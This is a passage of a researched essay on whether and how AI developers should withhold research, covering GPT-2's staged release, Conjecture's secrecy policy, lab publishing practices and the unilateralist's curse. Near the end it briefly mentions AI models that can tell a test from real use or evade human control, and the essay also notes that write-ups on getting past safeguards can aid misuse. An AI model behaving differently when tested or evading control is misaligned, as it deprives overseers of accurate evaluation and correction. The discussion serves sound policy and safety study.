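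By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The same month *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had made their own version of the full model. The students adapted another team's published code and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description, by collecting web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and approved. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned the data, because it had given few details. Their model still did about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

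The students released their model, arguing that many others could do the same and that large language models were the best available tool for recognizing text that such models generate. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also planned to publish a copy, but Solaiman and colleagues report that he changed his mind after discussing it with other researchers.

The public therefore had something close to the full model about six months after OpenAI announced it, and more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Training a comparable model has since become much cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, that the original training cost about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model in three hours, for about $73, that scored slightly higher than the original on a set of 22 tests. When a developer publishes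 its method but withholds the weights, falling computing costs limit how long it can keep others from having a similar model, even if nobody leaks anything.

### What OpenAI learned about misuse

When it released the full model in November 2019, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Much of what it knew came from monitoring websites and forums where people had previously organized hate or disinformation campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues write that some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but showed little technical understanding and shared no clearly malicious code. The discussion, which they attribute to press coverage of the February announcement, had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's warning had therefore created an attention hazard, though apparently a small one.

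OpenAI divided possible misusers of GPT-2 into unskilled people with few resources, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones. The well-resourced groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive, but they do not plan on public forums, so OpenAI's monitoring revealed almost nothing about them. Withholding the model also did least to stop them, because they could train their own. Szilard and Pegram had kept silent to hinder a government with capable physicists, whereas OpenAI's decision mainly affected people who turned out to have little idea how to use the model.

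The delay did give researchers time to study some of the ways GPT-2 could be misused. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text on a scale of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. These results showed that readers could find the text credible and that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any extremists had tried.

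The search for a defence was less successful. OpenAI built a detector that recognized about 95 per cent of the text generated by the full model. Suppose that it also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and that one post in a hundred came from GPT-2. Of 10,000 posts, the detector would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. OpenAI had no repair to wait for before publishing, unlike Microsoft's team with its paper on DNA screening.

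OpenAI found out more about misuse after it changed how it distributed its models. From June 2020 it kept the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. This let the company see how people used GPT-3 and cut off their access. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, often in ways that it had not expected or that were more common than it had expected. It had prepared for political disinformation, but also found advertisements for dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of the model's answers because it feared long misleading articles, but the limit made little difference to how often people broke the rules.

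OpenAI was therefore partly right in 2019, when it listed spam among the misuses it feared. But its list was a poor guide to what to prevent, because OpenAI did not specify who would misuse the model or how.

### Advice for the whole field

In 2019 OpenAI also joined a project on publication norms run by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. The project's 2021 white paper makes six recommendations for maximizing the benefits of publishing AI research while reducing the harms. They are for individual researchers, the leaders of research organizations, and conferences and journals.

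The Partnership treats openness as a matter of degree and thinks that publishing as openly as possible will usually be the responsible choice. When it is not, researchers can publish an insight without the trained model, or release the model without fully explaining how they trained it. They can share the work only with trusted colleagues or with people who apply for it. They can also choose when to publish, either by announcing a release date in advance so that others can prepare or by waiting for an event, such as another group independently coming close to the same result.

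The Partnership also explains why AI researchers cannot simply copy the practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw first tells whoever maintains the software. If a researcher finds a way to make realistic fake videos, the weakness is in human eyesight, which nobody can patch. She could warn the people who work on detecting fakes, but she would have to verify their identities, and asking around for the right people might itself reveal her discovery.

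Some organizations were exploring ways to review their work internally before publication. The Partnership suggests identifying low-risk papers quickly so that review does not delay every paper, because researchers may avoid an overly cumbersome process. It also warns that a company might adopt a very restrictive policy in the name of responsibility when its real aim is to protect its intellectual property.

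Researchers seem to have welcomed the idea of review. In a 2019 survey, published in 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought that machine-learning institutions should review research for possible harms before publication. It is easy to agree with this in general, however, and the survey did not test whether the same people would accept a decision to hold back their own papers. They also answered three years before ChatGPT made language models a large business.

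### Secrecy at Conjecture and MIRI

OpenAI had worried that people would misuse a particular model. Other groups worry more about methods, because a better way of training AI systems could help every developer build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to control them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, made nondisclosure its default in 2018, so its researchers keep results internal unless they explicitly decide to release them.

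Leahy, who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, later helped found Conjecture, an AI company in London. In 2022 Conjecture published its internal policy on information hazards, partly so that outsiders could hold it to its rules and other organizations could adopt similar ones. The policy applies only to information that could directly advance the capabilities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It explicitly excludes information that would only embarrass the company.

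The policy lists code that trains networks faster, new techniques for doing so, and theories that lead to such techniques as obvious examples of hazardous information. As a precaution against attention hazards, it also forbids employees to reveal that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a published technique. A competitor might learn which of thousands of published ideas was worth trying from what Conjecture's engineers chose to work on, much as Flerov drew his conclusions from what American physicists had stopped publishing.

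Conjecture gives each project one of three levels of secrecy. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. A private project is open to specified groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another research organization, and a public project is open to anyone. The company assigns levels to whole projects because employees would find it hard to remember the status of a hundred ideas, although this makes some harmless material secret.

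Conjecture explains the short lists with a calculation. If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is *pⁿ*. For 30 people, that chance is 74 per cent if each is 99 per cent reliable, and 21 per cent if each is 95 per cent reliable. These reliability figures are only illustrative, but the result fits Fouchier's remark that a secret gets out once more than ten people have it.

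Leahy, as the appointed coordinator, has access to every secret and private project. He and the project's leader decide each project's level of secrecy at the start. Anyone may ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy must justify a refusal. A secret project can become private only if all its members and Leahy agree. To make a private project public, all its members must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy. Anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior managers, loses their job.

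The coordinator's wide access addresses a problem that American physicists had in 1940, when Turner, Szilard and the Berkeley group each knew a different part of the route to plutonium. Someone who sees all the projects has a chance of noticing connections that employees who know only their own projects might miss. But the arrangement depends heavily on one person, who runs the company and so has a commercial interest in its secrets.

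Conjecture identifies both the kind of result it fears and the developers who would use it, so its fear is more specific than general unease about research. But the steps from faster training to a catastrophe are much less definite than those from a reactor to a plutonium bomb. Under Conjecture's policy, a technical project should also normally start as secret if it "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress", which is close to general caution. People who agree about the danger disagree about whether such caution does any good.

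### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Conjecture and MIRI are small organizations. The companies that build the most powerful models have more results to withhold and would gain more commercially by withholding them.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, stated in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress. It has also said that it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish and decides case by case, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating capabilities. Difficult cases go through a formal review for information hazards. This approach leaves more to the reviewers' judgement than Conjecture's does, and outsiders know less about how the reviewers will decide.

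*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, collects comments on publishing from current and former employees of the leading companies. In late 2023 a prominent Anthropic employee told the essay's author that the company would publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things", but had to consider whether a paper was worth the time to write.

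Google DeepMind's practice is known mainly from an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, which the essay summarizes. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former employees said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models.

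A fixed six-month delay fits a commercial motive better than a concern about misuse. In a fast-moving market, a company gets most of the benefit of a lead within six months, but a dangerous result is still dangerous after that unless somebody has used the time to prepare. Microsoft's team, by contrast, tied its delay to a fix. The embargo could still reduce some harms by accident, because competitors cannot misuse a method they are unable to copy.

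OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important. The evidence on whether it has kept sharing that research is mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people at the company worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech and bioweapons, but that most of their work was unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring objections. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks.

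### Publishing the outputs and keeping the model

The rules at Conjecture, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly concern methods. A developer can also withhold a model or its outputs, and it can publish one of the three while withholding another. OpenAI described GPT-2's method but withheld the weights, and in 2026 it published many results from a model that it neither released nor fully described.

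In May 2026 OpenAI shared a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, that it had found while evaluating an unreleased model. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. In September *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI said the internal model it had used was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its most powerful model on sale.

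On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families, and many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date.

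OpenAI did not name the model and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, did not publish the prompts, the instructions given to it. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about the release. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged AI companies to publish such results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power, and not turn breakthroughs into marketing exercises. OpenAI followed the group's advice on computing power more closely than its other recommendations.

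Most theorems about operator algebras have no obvious harmful use, so OpenAI had little reason to fear publishing them. It had more reason to fear releasing the model, because a system that can solve open problems across mathematics may also have capabilities with obvious misuses. The case for publishing the prompts is harder to judge, because they might help competitors get more out of their own models but would also show how much the mathematicians had helped the system.

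Publishing the outputs let other people check them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, but they would need access to check claims about how the model found the proof, and have had to take OpenAI's word for those.

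The manuscripts also showed that such a model was possible and roughly how much computing it needed for each result. This could encourage other companies to build one, much as the bombing of Hiroshima encouraged the Soviet Union to enlarge its programme. Someone who shared Conjecture's fears might therefore consider the announcement more dangerous than any of the theorems.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in a different way, by releasing the model without some of its abilities. On 1 September 2026 it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own risk classification. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

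It is much clearer how this model could be misused than it was for GPT-2. Criminals and governments already break into computers, and a model that finds and exploits flaws could help them break into more. Software makers can use a delay to repair the flaws. Because OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, it can tighten the limits or withdraw a user's access later, which would be impossible if it had published the weights. The arrangement resembles the tiers that IBBIS uses for the data on redesigned proteins, except that OpenAI decides for itself who gets access to the restricted material and also sells the product.

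### Telling commercial secrecy from hazard review

A company may withhold a training method because it is dangerous or to keep it from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which from the absence of a paper. The company may also have both motives, since a method that makes models much more capable is valuable and, in Conjecture's view, hazardous.

Decisions about publishing safety research ought to reveal more about companies' motives, because a company that cared only about preventing harm would usually want its competitors' models to be safe too. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that companies have other reasons to keep such work to themselves. Customers may choose the company with the safest model, and it loses that advantage if competitors can copy its methods. If governments tighten the rules, a company that already knows how to comply will be ahead. A company might also withhold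 a safety method it finds too expensive to use, because critics would ask why it was not using it.

Car makers seem to behave this way. The essay cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people in the self-driving car industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage that belonged to the company. This makes it plausible that AI companies hoard safety research, but does not show that they do.

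The essay's author is confident that the companies keep some safety research internal but is much less sure why. The author thinks ordinary reasons probably explain most of it. Writing a good paper takes time, and many useful improvements are too small or too close to published work to justify a paper. Some safety research is also hazardous to publish. An account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same, and a technique for understanding a model's inner workings might show how to make it more capable.

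A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the author that it had become much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Such a rule can protect the public and spare a company bad publicity at the same time. Microsoft's team followed much the same rule when it delayed its DNA-screening paper. Outsiders can judge that delay because they know what the flaw was, who was repairing it and when they finished. If a company doesn't disclose any of this, even afterwards, outsiders can't tell whether it withheld the research for the public's safety or for its own benefit.

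Dividing research into safety and capabilities does not settle what to withhold either, because one technique can serve both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and then made chatbots commercially successful. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it had developed its InstructGPT models, trained to follow users' intentions, for long-term safety research, and that customers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. A reviewer who wanted to publish safety research and withhold capabilities research would have had to classify the technique before anyone knew how useful it would be.

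Publishing can also serve a commercial purpose, so a laboratory's motives can't be judged simply by whether it publishes or withholds research. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that the mathematical papers may help OpenAI persuade investors that it is close to AGI before it sells shares to the public. This is speculation, and OpenAI says it wants to enable further progress in mathematics.

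Companies can share hazardous results with one another without publishing them, as Szilard's friends proposed in 1939. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in 2023, announced in March 2025 that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability. A company that withheld a result from the public but shared it with its competitors would give up much of its commercial advantage, which would be fairly good evidence that it was worried about misuse. But according to the essay, the agreement does not appear to cover methods for making models safer, and it is unclear how binding it is. The public would also have no direct way of knowing what the companies had exchanged.

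The essay also proposes that independent auditors read the companies' unpublished safety research under a duty of confidentiality. The Corson panel examined the government's secret evidence in much the same way and published its conclusions. An auditor could compare each paper's contents with the stated reason for withholding it and, without revealing the results, report how many of the reasons were justified.

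## Why general caution is thought ineffective, and the case for it

The Corson panel rejected general caution for American universities in 1982, and some AI researchers reject it for their own field. Others think AI is the one field where it makes sense.

### The argument against general caution

A reviewer needs a specific path to harm that she can check. For the paper on hospital locks, she can find out how many hospitals use the lock, whether a thief could buy the magnet and how soon the manufacturer could change the design. Without such a path, she can only ask whether the work might somehow contribute to harm. The Corson panel's four conditions were more useful than that question because they were specific enough for a reviewer to find that a paper failed them.

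Few papers are clearly free of this vaguer worry. The chemistry used to make fertilizer is also used to make explosives, and better weather forecasts help anyone planning an air raid. A rule against publishing anything that might help someone build a weapon would cover much of physics, chemistry and engineering.

A researcher who withheld work out of general caution would often change little, because other people are working on the same problems. One example is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano writes that people came up with it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. OpenAI staff had discussed it before the company trained the model. Anyone who discovered it in those months and kept quiet would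 have delayed it very little.

The harms of withholding research, on the other hand, are certain. Other scientists and people working on defences can't use or correct the result, and its author gets no credit for it. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) describes the loss of correction in AI safety. Beren, who had worked in the field at Conjecture, writes that people often told him they had an idea too dangerous to share. When he eventually heard the idea, it had often been in the machine-learning literature for years, with mixed results.

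Beren thinks secrecy causes this mistake. Someone who believes her idea is dangerous has little reason to search the literature for it, since she doesn't plan to pursue it, and she may feel that testing it would be wrong. So she never learns that it is old or doesn't work. She may also gain status from having a dangerous secret, and nobody can show that she is exaggerating. Even if she searched the literature and found nothing, that would be weak evidence that her idea is new, because researchers rarely publish their failures.

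He would call an AI idea hazardous only given strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works on real systems at scale, is not already reasonably well known, and has no bearing on safety. He relies on personal experience and doesn't count how many supposed hazards turned out to be harmless. He also accepts that someone who found a way to train models 100 times faster should generally not share it.

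A last objection is that people ignore rules that cover everything. If a laboratory marks all its papers as hazardous, nobody can tell from the mark which ones to guard, and researchers who see harmless work held up may start to treat review as a formality. There is less evidence for this objection than for the others. The Partnership on AI's warning that researchers might avoid a cumbersome review was a prediction.

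### An illustrative model

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Withholding a result pays when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *V*

Here *p* is the chance that a capable adversary lacks the result and would use it, *q* is the chance that nobody finds it independently in time, and *H* is the harm the adversary would do. *V* is the value lost by withholding, including any help the result would have given defenders. The numbers in the table are invented, and the unit is the value of one ordinary paper.

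| Case | *p* | *q* | *H* | Harm avoided per paper | Value lost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result with a specific misuse path | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10,000 | 400 | 20 |
| Vaguely relevant paper, one author withholds | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The same, but misuse is ten times as likely | 0.002 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Vaguely relevant paper, the whole field withholds | 0.0002 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 1.6 | 1 |

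The specific result is worth withholding even though it is 20 times as valuable as an ordinary paper, because its expected harm is 20 times larger again. Withholding 1,000 vaguely relevant papers like the one in the second row would avoid 200 units of harm but lose 1,000 units of value.

If ten of those 1,000 papers account for all the risk, a reviewer who could identify them would avoid the same 200 units of harm by withholding them, and lose only 10 units of value. Naming a path to misuse helps mainly because it lets her find these ten papers and release the other 990.

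The case against withholding the vague papers is uncertain because it depends on the estimates of *p* and *H*. With these figures, withholding one of them does as much good as harm if *p* is 1 in 1,000. The table's second and third rows use values on either side of that, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500, and nobody can measure a probability that small for a harm that nobody has described. Someone who thinks *H* could include human extinction would also put it far above 10,000, and would then favour withholding even at 1 in 5,000.

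### How publication helps attackers and defenders

The model's *V* combines opposing effects, because the same paper can help both people who want to do harm and people who want to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which side benefits more. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, so a paper that fails its test may still be worth publishing.

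Publication helps attackers only if they would not otherwise discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another. They must also read the paper, understand it and be able to apply it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and skill. The attackers who gain most are therefore those capable enough to use the result but not to find it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". German physicists in 1940 were near the top of this zone for the carbon measurement, since Heisenberg had already estimated the figure.

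How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already know about the danger, how many more people would work on it after publication, and whether a solution exists that they can spread cheaply. Publishing a software flaw after warning the software's maker usually improves security, because programmers can often write a repair within weeks, computers install it automatically, and other people would probably have found the flaw anyway.

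Flaws in mechanical locks are harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that no simple countermeasure fully prevented this except giving up master keys, so building owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing nuclear engineering research favours attackers even more, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help other countries build better bunkers.

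Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have borrowed too much from computer security. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news, defended publishing it with familiar arguments from that field, that malicious users could easily build their own version and that defenders needed to study the attack. But AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which works because people recognize one another by voice.

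Automatic detection only partly solves the problem. To catch fake voices, a telephone company might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When Grover's makers discarded the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of those.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security, though they don't estimate the fraction. Their argument is weaker for some newer risks, such as models whose main misuse is breaking into computers. Defenders can repair the flaws such a model finds, so the norms of computer security may fit fairly well.

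Unlike general caution, their framework gives a reviewer specific questions to ask, even when she cannot describe every step to a disaster. She can find out whether a defence exists, who would have to adopt it and what an attacker would still need.

### If others will publish anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to consider instead what they would like the whole field to decide. This moves a vaguely relevant paper from the second row of the table to the fourth. The chance that nobody else finds the result rises from 0.1 if one author withholds it to 0.8 if everyone working on the problem withholds such papers, which makes withholding worthwhile.

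This is the right question for a journal, a funder or a government, whose rules apply to many people. It is less helpful to a lone author. If her colleagues will publish next month whatever she does, her silence loses the value of her paper and hardly delays anyone. Her silence could do more good if they followed her example, but general caution gives her little to persuade them with. Szilard found it hard to persuade Joliot in 1939, even though he could name both the number he wanted to keep secret and the weapon he feared.

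Governments can sometimes arrange collective restraint when individuals cannot. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports a 2026 statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include the chief executives of two competitors, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The request concerns the speed of development rather than publication, but it addresses the same problem, that a company which holds back alone may only fall behind.

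### The unilateralist's curse

A group's silence is fragile because any one member can break it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too much publishing even if everyone wants only the common good. Each person estimates the net benefit of publishing, with some error. The average estimate may be about right, but the person with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone.

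Suppose that publishing a result would do harm of size 1, and that each person's estimate has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A person then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. If *N* people have the result and judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ

This comes to about 50 per cent for four people, 58 per cent for five and 97 per cent for twenty.

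The size of the errors matters as much as the number of people. In the same calculation, halving the standard deviation lowers the chance that one of five people publishes to 11 per cent, and doubling it raises the chance to 84 per cent. People are likely to disagree more about a vague danger than about one whose steps they can examine, so a group will find it harder to keep quiet about the vague one. Describing the steps to the others may bring their estimates closer together, although the description can itself be hazardous.

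Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb article that *The Progressive* published in 1979. By their count, four governments already knew how the bomb worked and had each kept it secret. The example fits the model loosely, because governments keep such secrets for their own advantage, and the magazine's editors disagreed with them about the value of secrecy as well as the danger.

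Bostrom and colleagues' other nuclear example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that fission could produce an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, but after the war began he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. They say he set off the British bomb project on his own. This probably overstates his role, since Thomson had already decided in spring 1939 to warn the British government.

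"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so. They can share the evidence and discuss it, or set a higher bar by assuming that everyone else who has the result would prefer to keep it secret and asking whether publication still looks worthwhile. In one version of the paper's model, two people should each act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it at more than 1. A majority vote also works well. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they agreed on guidelines.

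The unilateralist's curse is reversed when every member of a group can veto publication. The group will then withhold too much, because its most pessimistic member decides. At Conjecture, where members of a private project have such a veto, one unusually worried employee can block publication of a harmless project.

One objection is that people who acted alone have contributed a great deal to science and politics. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of the officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote on whether to act could include the public as well as officials. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse might do some good in an overly deferential society. Nobody has counted the good and bad results of acting alone, so we can't tell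 from history how strong the presumption against it should be.

### The case for caution in AI

The best case for general caution comes from people who expect superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if somebody builds it before anyone knows how to control it. They think even small contributions matter. If a paper raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, which far outweighs the value of most papers. This argument applies even if the paper is dull and no adversary ever reads it.

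Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, distinguishes single dangerous inventions from series of small inventions that gradually become dangerous together. His example of a series is deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. A reviewer who examined each paper on image generation separately might have found nothing to withhold, although the papers together let people put celebrities' faces into pornography. Hagendorff would have reviewers consider how large and imminent a harm is, how easily people could get the knowledge, how much skill misusing it would take and whether anyone would notice. He would still expect many decisions to concern a particular application, since he thinks researchers regularly publish findings that others are almost certain to abuse.

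AI also differs from the technologies the Corson panel had in mind because its capabilities are general. A better alloy has a limited number of uses, whereas a more capable model can help with fraud, breaking into computers, propaganda and perhaps weapons. On this view, it is a mistake to require a reviewer to identify one specific path to harm, because the reviewer may be unable to choose one only because there are so many. But the same generality makes AI useful for medicine, teaching and defence, so the argument depends on whether a general improvement does more harm than good, which nobody has measured.

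People also tend to recognize dangerous lines of research late. Szilard complained in 1935 that many would think it too early to act until it was too late, and five years passed before Turner described the route to plutonium. Critics of OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 objected that nobody could control the model's text well enough to automate a disinformation campaign. Shevlane and Dafoe report that newer models had already begun to give users more control, for example by letting them supply an article's title. They recommend judging a paper by the family of methods it is likely to lead to. Reviewers would then have to do more than look for a finished weapon, but they would still have to judge where the research is heading.

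Szilard is a less convincing example than he seems, because his 1936 fear about a heavy neutron proved unfounded. People remember the early warnings that came true. To judge how much weight to give such a warning, one would need to know how many others were wrong, and no list of them exists.

### Capabilities and control as a race

Some AI safety researchers describe the problem as a race between learning to build a dangerous AI and learning to control one. If nobody knows how much of either kind of knowledge is needed, a paper improves the odds that control comes first when its ratio of control knowledge to capabilities knowledge is higher than the rest of the field's. If the field gains one unit of knowledge about control for every 20 about capabilities, for example, a paper that adds one unit to each would help, even though it also brings dangerous AI closer.

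Advocates of secrecy reply that few papers pass this test. Far more people work on capabilities than on control, and they have more money, so they can make more use of almost any insight into how AI works. Work on control may also need more time because its steps have to be done in order. Some would therefore share nearly all ideas about AI only with trusted colleagues, including ideas meant to make it safer.

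One practical objection to general caution is that a new idea alone seldom changes what a large laboratory does, because its researchers already have more ideas than they can test and mostly ignore those without strong evidence. Beren adds that capabilities researchers already share their work freely and learn quickly from experiments, so safety researchers who hide results from one another will fall further behind. He also doubts that a small trusted circle could replace open publication, since most advances in a science come from people outside the field's early circle. Einstein, for example, was a patent clerk who could not have built on theoretical physics if professors at a few universities had kept it to themselves.

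Both sides are arguing about how much research helps relative to how much it harms, but there is no standard way to measure this. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* points out that whether a piece of research helps or harms depends on the other work that will eventually lead to superintelligent AI. The same safety result might therefore help in one decade and do harm in another. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* says that because most of the ways in which research could make AI safer have not happened yet, people can argue for whichever answer they like, and will be tempted to conclude that their own work does good.

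### Who would find the result anyway?

Caution can apply to one line of research rather than a whole field. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher interested in how the brain works, hopes that scientists will reverse-engineer the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, later rather than sooner. His worry is more specific than unease about AI in general because he identifies what researchers should not hurry to understand. But he doesn't name anyone who would misuse the knowledge.

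Beren's tests would probably miss such work. If advanced AI needs an idea that today's systems lack, the first pieces of that idea may do nothing impressive, just as early work on rocket fuel would not have made aeroplanes fly any better. A rule that applies only once an idea works at scale would cover improvements to existing models but not this kind of discovery.

A researcher who finds such a piece has to ask whether capabilities researchers would find and publish it anyway before anyone builds a dangerous system. If they would, she can put it aside, work on something else and discuss it freely once they publish it. She loses little by waiting if she has other useful things to do, and even less if the idea was wrong. If nobody else is likely to find it, her silence could matter a great deal, but it could also deprive safety researchers of something they would not get otherwise.

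The chance of independent discovery is hard to estimate even long afterwards. In the discussion under *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, commenters compare two discoveries made at Bell Labs in the 1940s. The team that invented the transistor worried that a university laboratory might get there first, so its silence would not have delayed the device for long. Claude Shannon's theory of information seems less likely to have been found soon by someone else. He showed that every communication channel has a capacity measurable in bits, whatever kind of message it carries. One commenter argues that hardly anyone else had noticed there was a problem to solve.

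Another commenter doubts that Shannon's work made much practical difference. He argues that once digital computers existed, engineers would soon have needed to correct transmission errors and would have worked out how. The reply was that a colleague who shared Shannon's office devised the first efficient error-correcting code within a few years of Shannon's theory. This suggests that the theory helped, but doesn't show what would have happened without it.

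The comparison strengthens the case for general caution in one respect. A withheld result stays secret longest when nobody else is looking for it, and the uses of such results may be the hardest to foresee. Reviewers can more easily check how a result on a well-known problem might be used, but more people are also working on that problem. The graphite measurement was unusual because Szilard could foresee its use and apparently nobody else had measured carbon as accurately.

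### The case for sharing what AI models can do

Christiano wrote his 2023 essay to explain why he was encouraging ARC Evals, a group he had helped to start, to publish more about its tests of language models. He wanted it to share its test tasks, the results and descriptions of what the models did well or badly. He also wanted it to include small improvements in the design of AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) when it could not easily separate them from the results.

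Christiano's main reason is that people who underestimate a model take too few precautions. A company may protect the model poorly against theft, wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use, or fail to notice that it could evade human control. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. Christiano thinks that a realistic improvement in public understanding could reduce the risk by tens of per cent.

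He accepts that publishing such information could attract investment and show researchers what to fix. But he argues that the people advancing AI fastest already know their models well, so they learn less from a published test than outsiders do. He also argues that faster progress now makes later progress somewhat slower, because companies will already have spent the money and made the easy improvements.

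His figures for agents show how this would work. He guesses that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, and that a day of preparation will be worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because more people will be studying the danger, and on systems like the ones that pose it. The later gain is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which cancels the day lost now. He thinks the half-day could reasonably be anything from 0 to 0.9. At 0 the whole day is lost, and at 0.9 the net gain is worth 0.8 of a day now.

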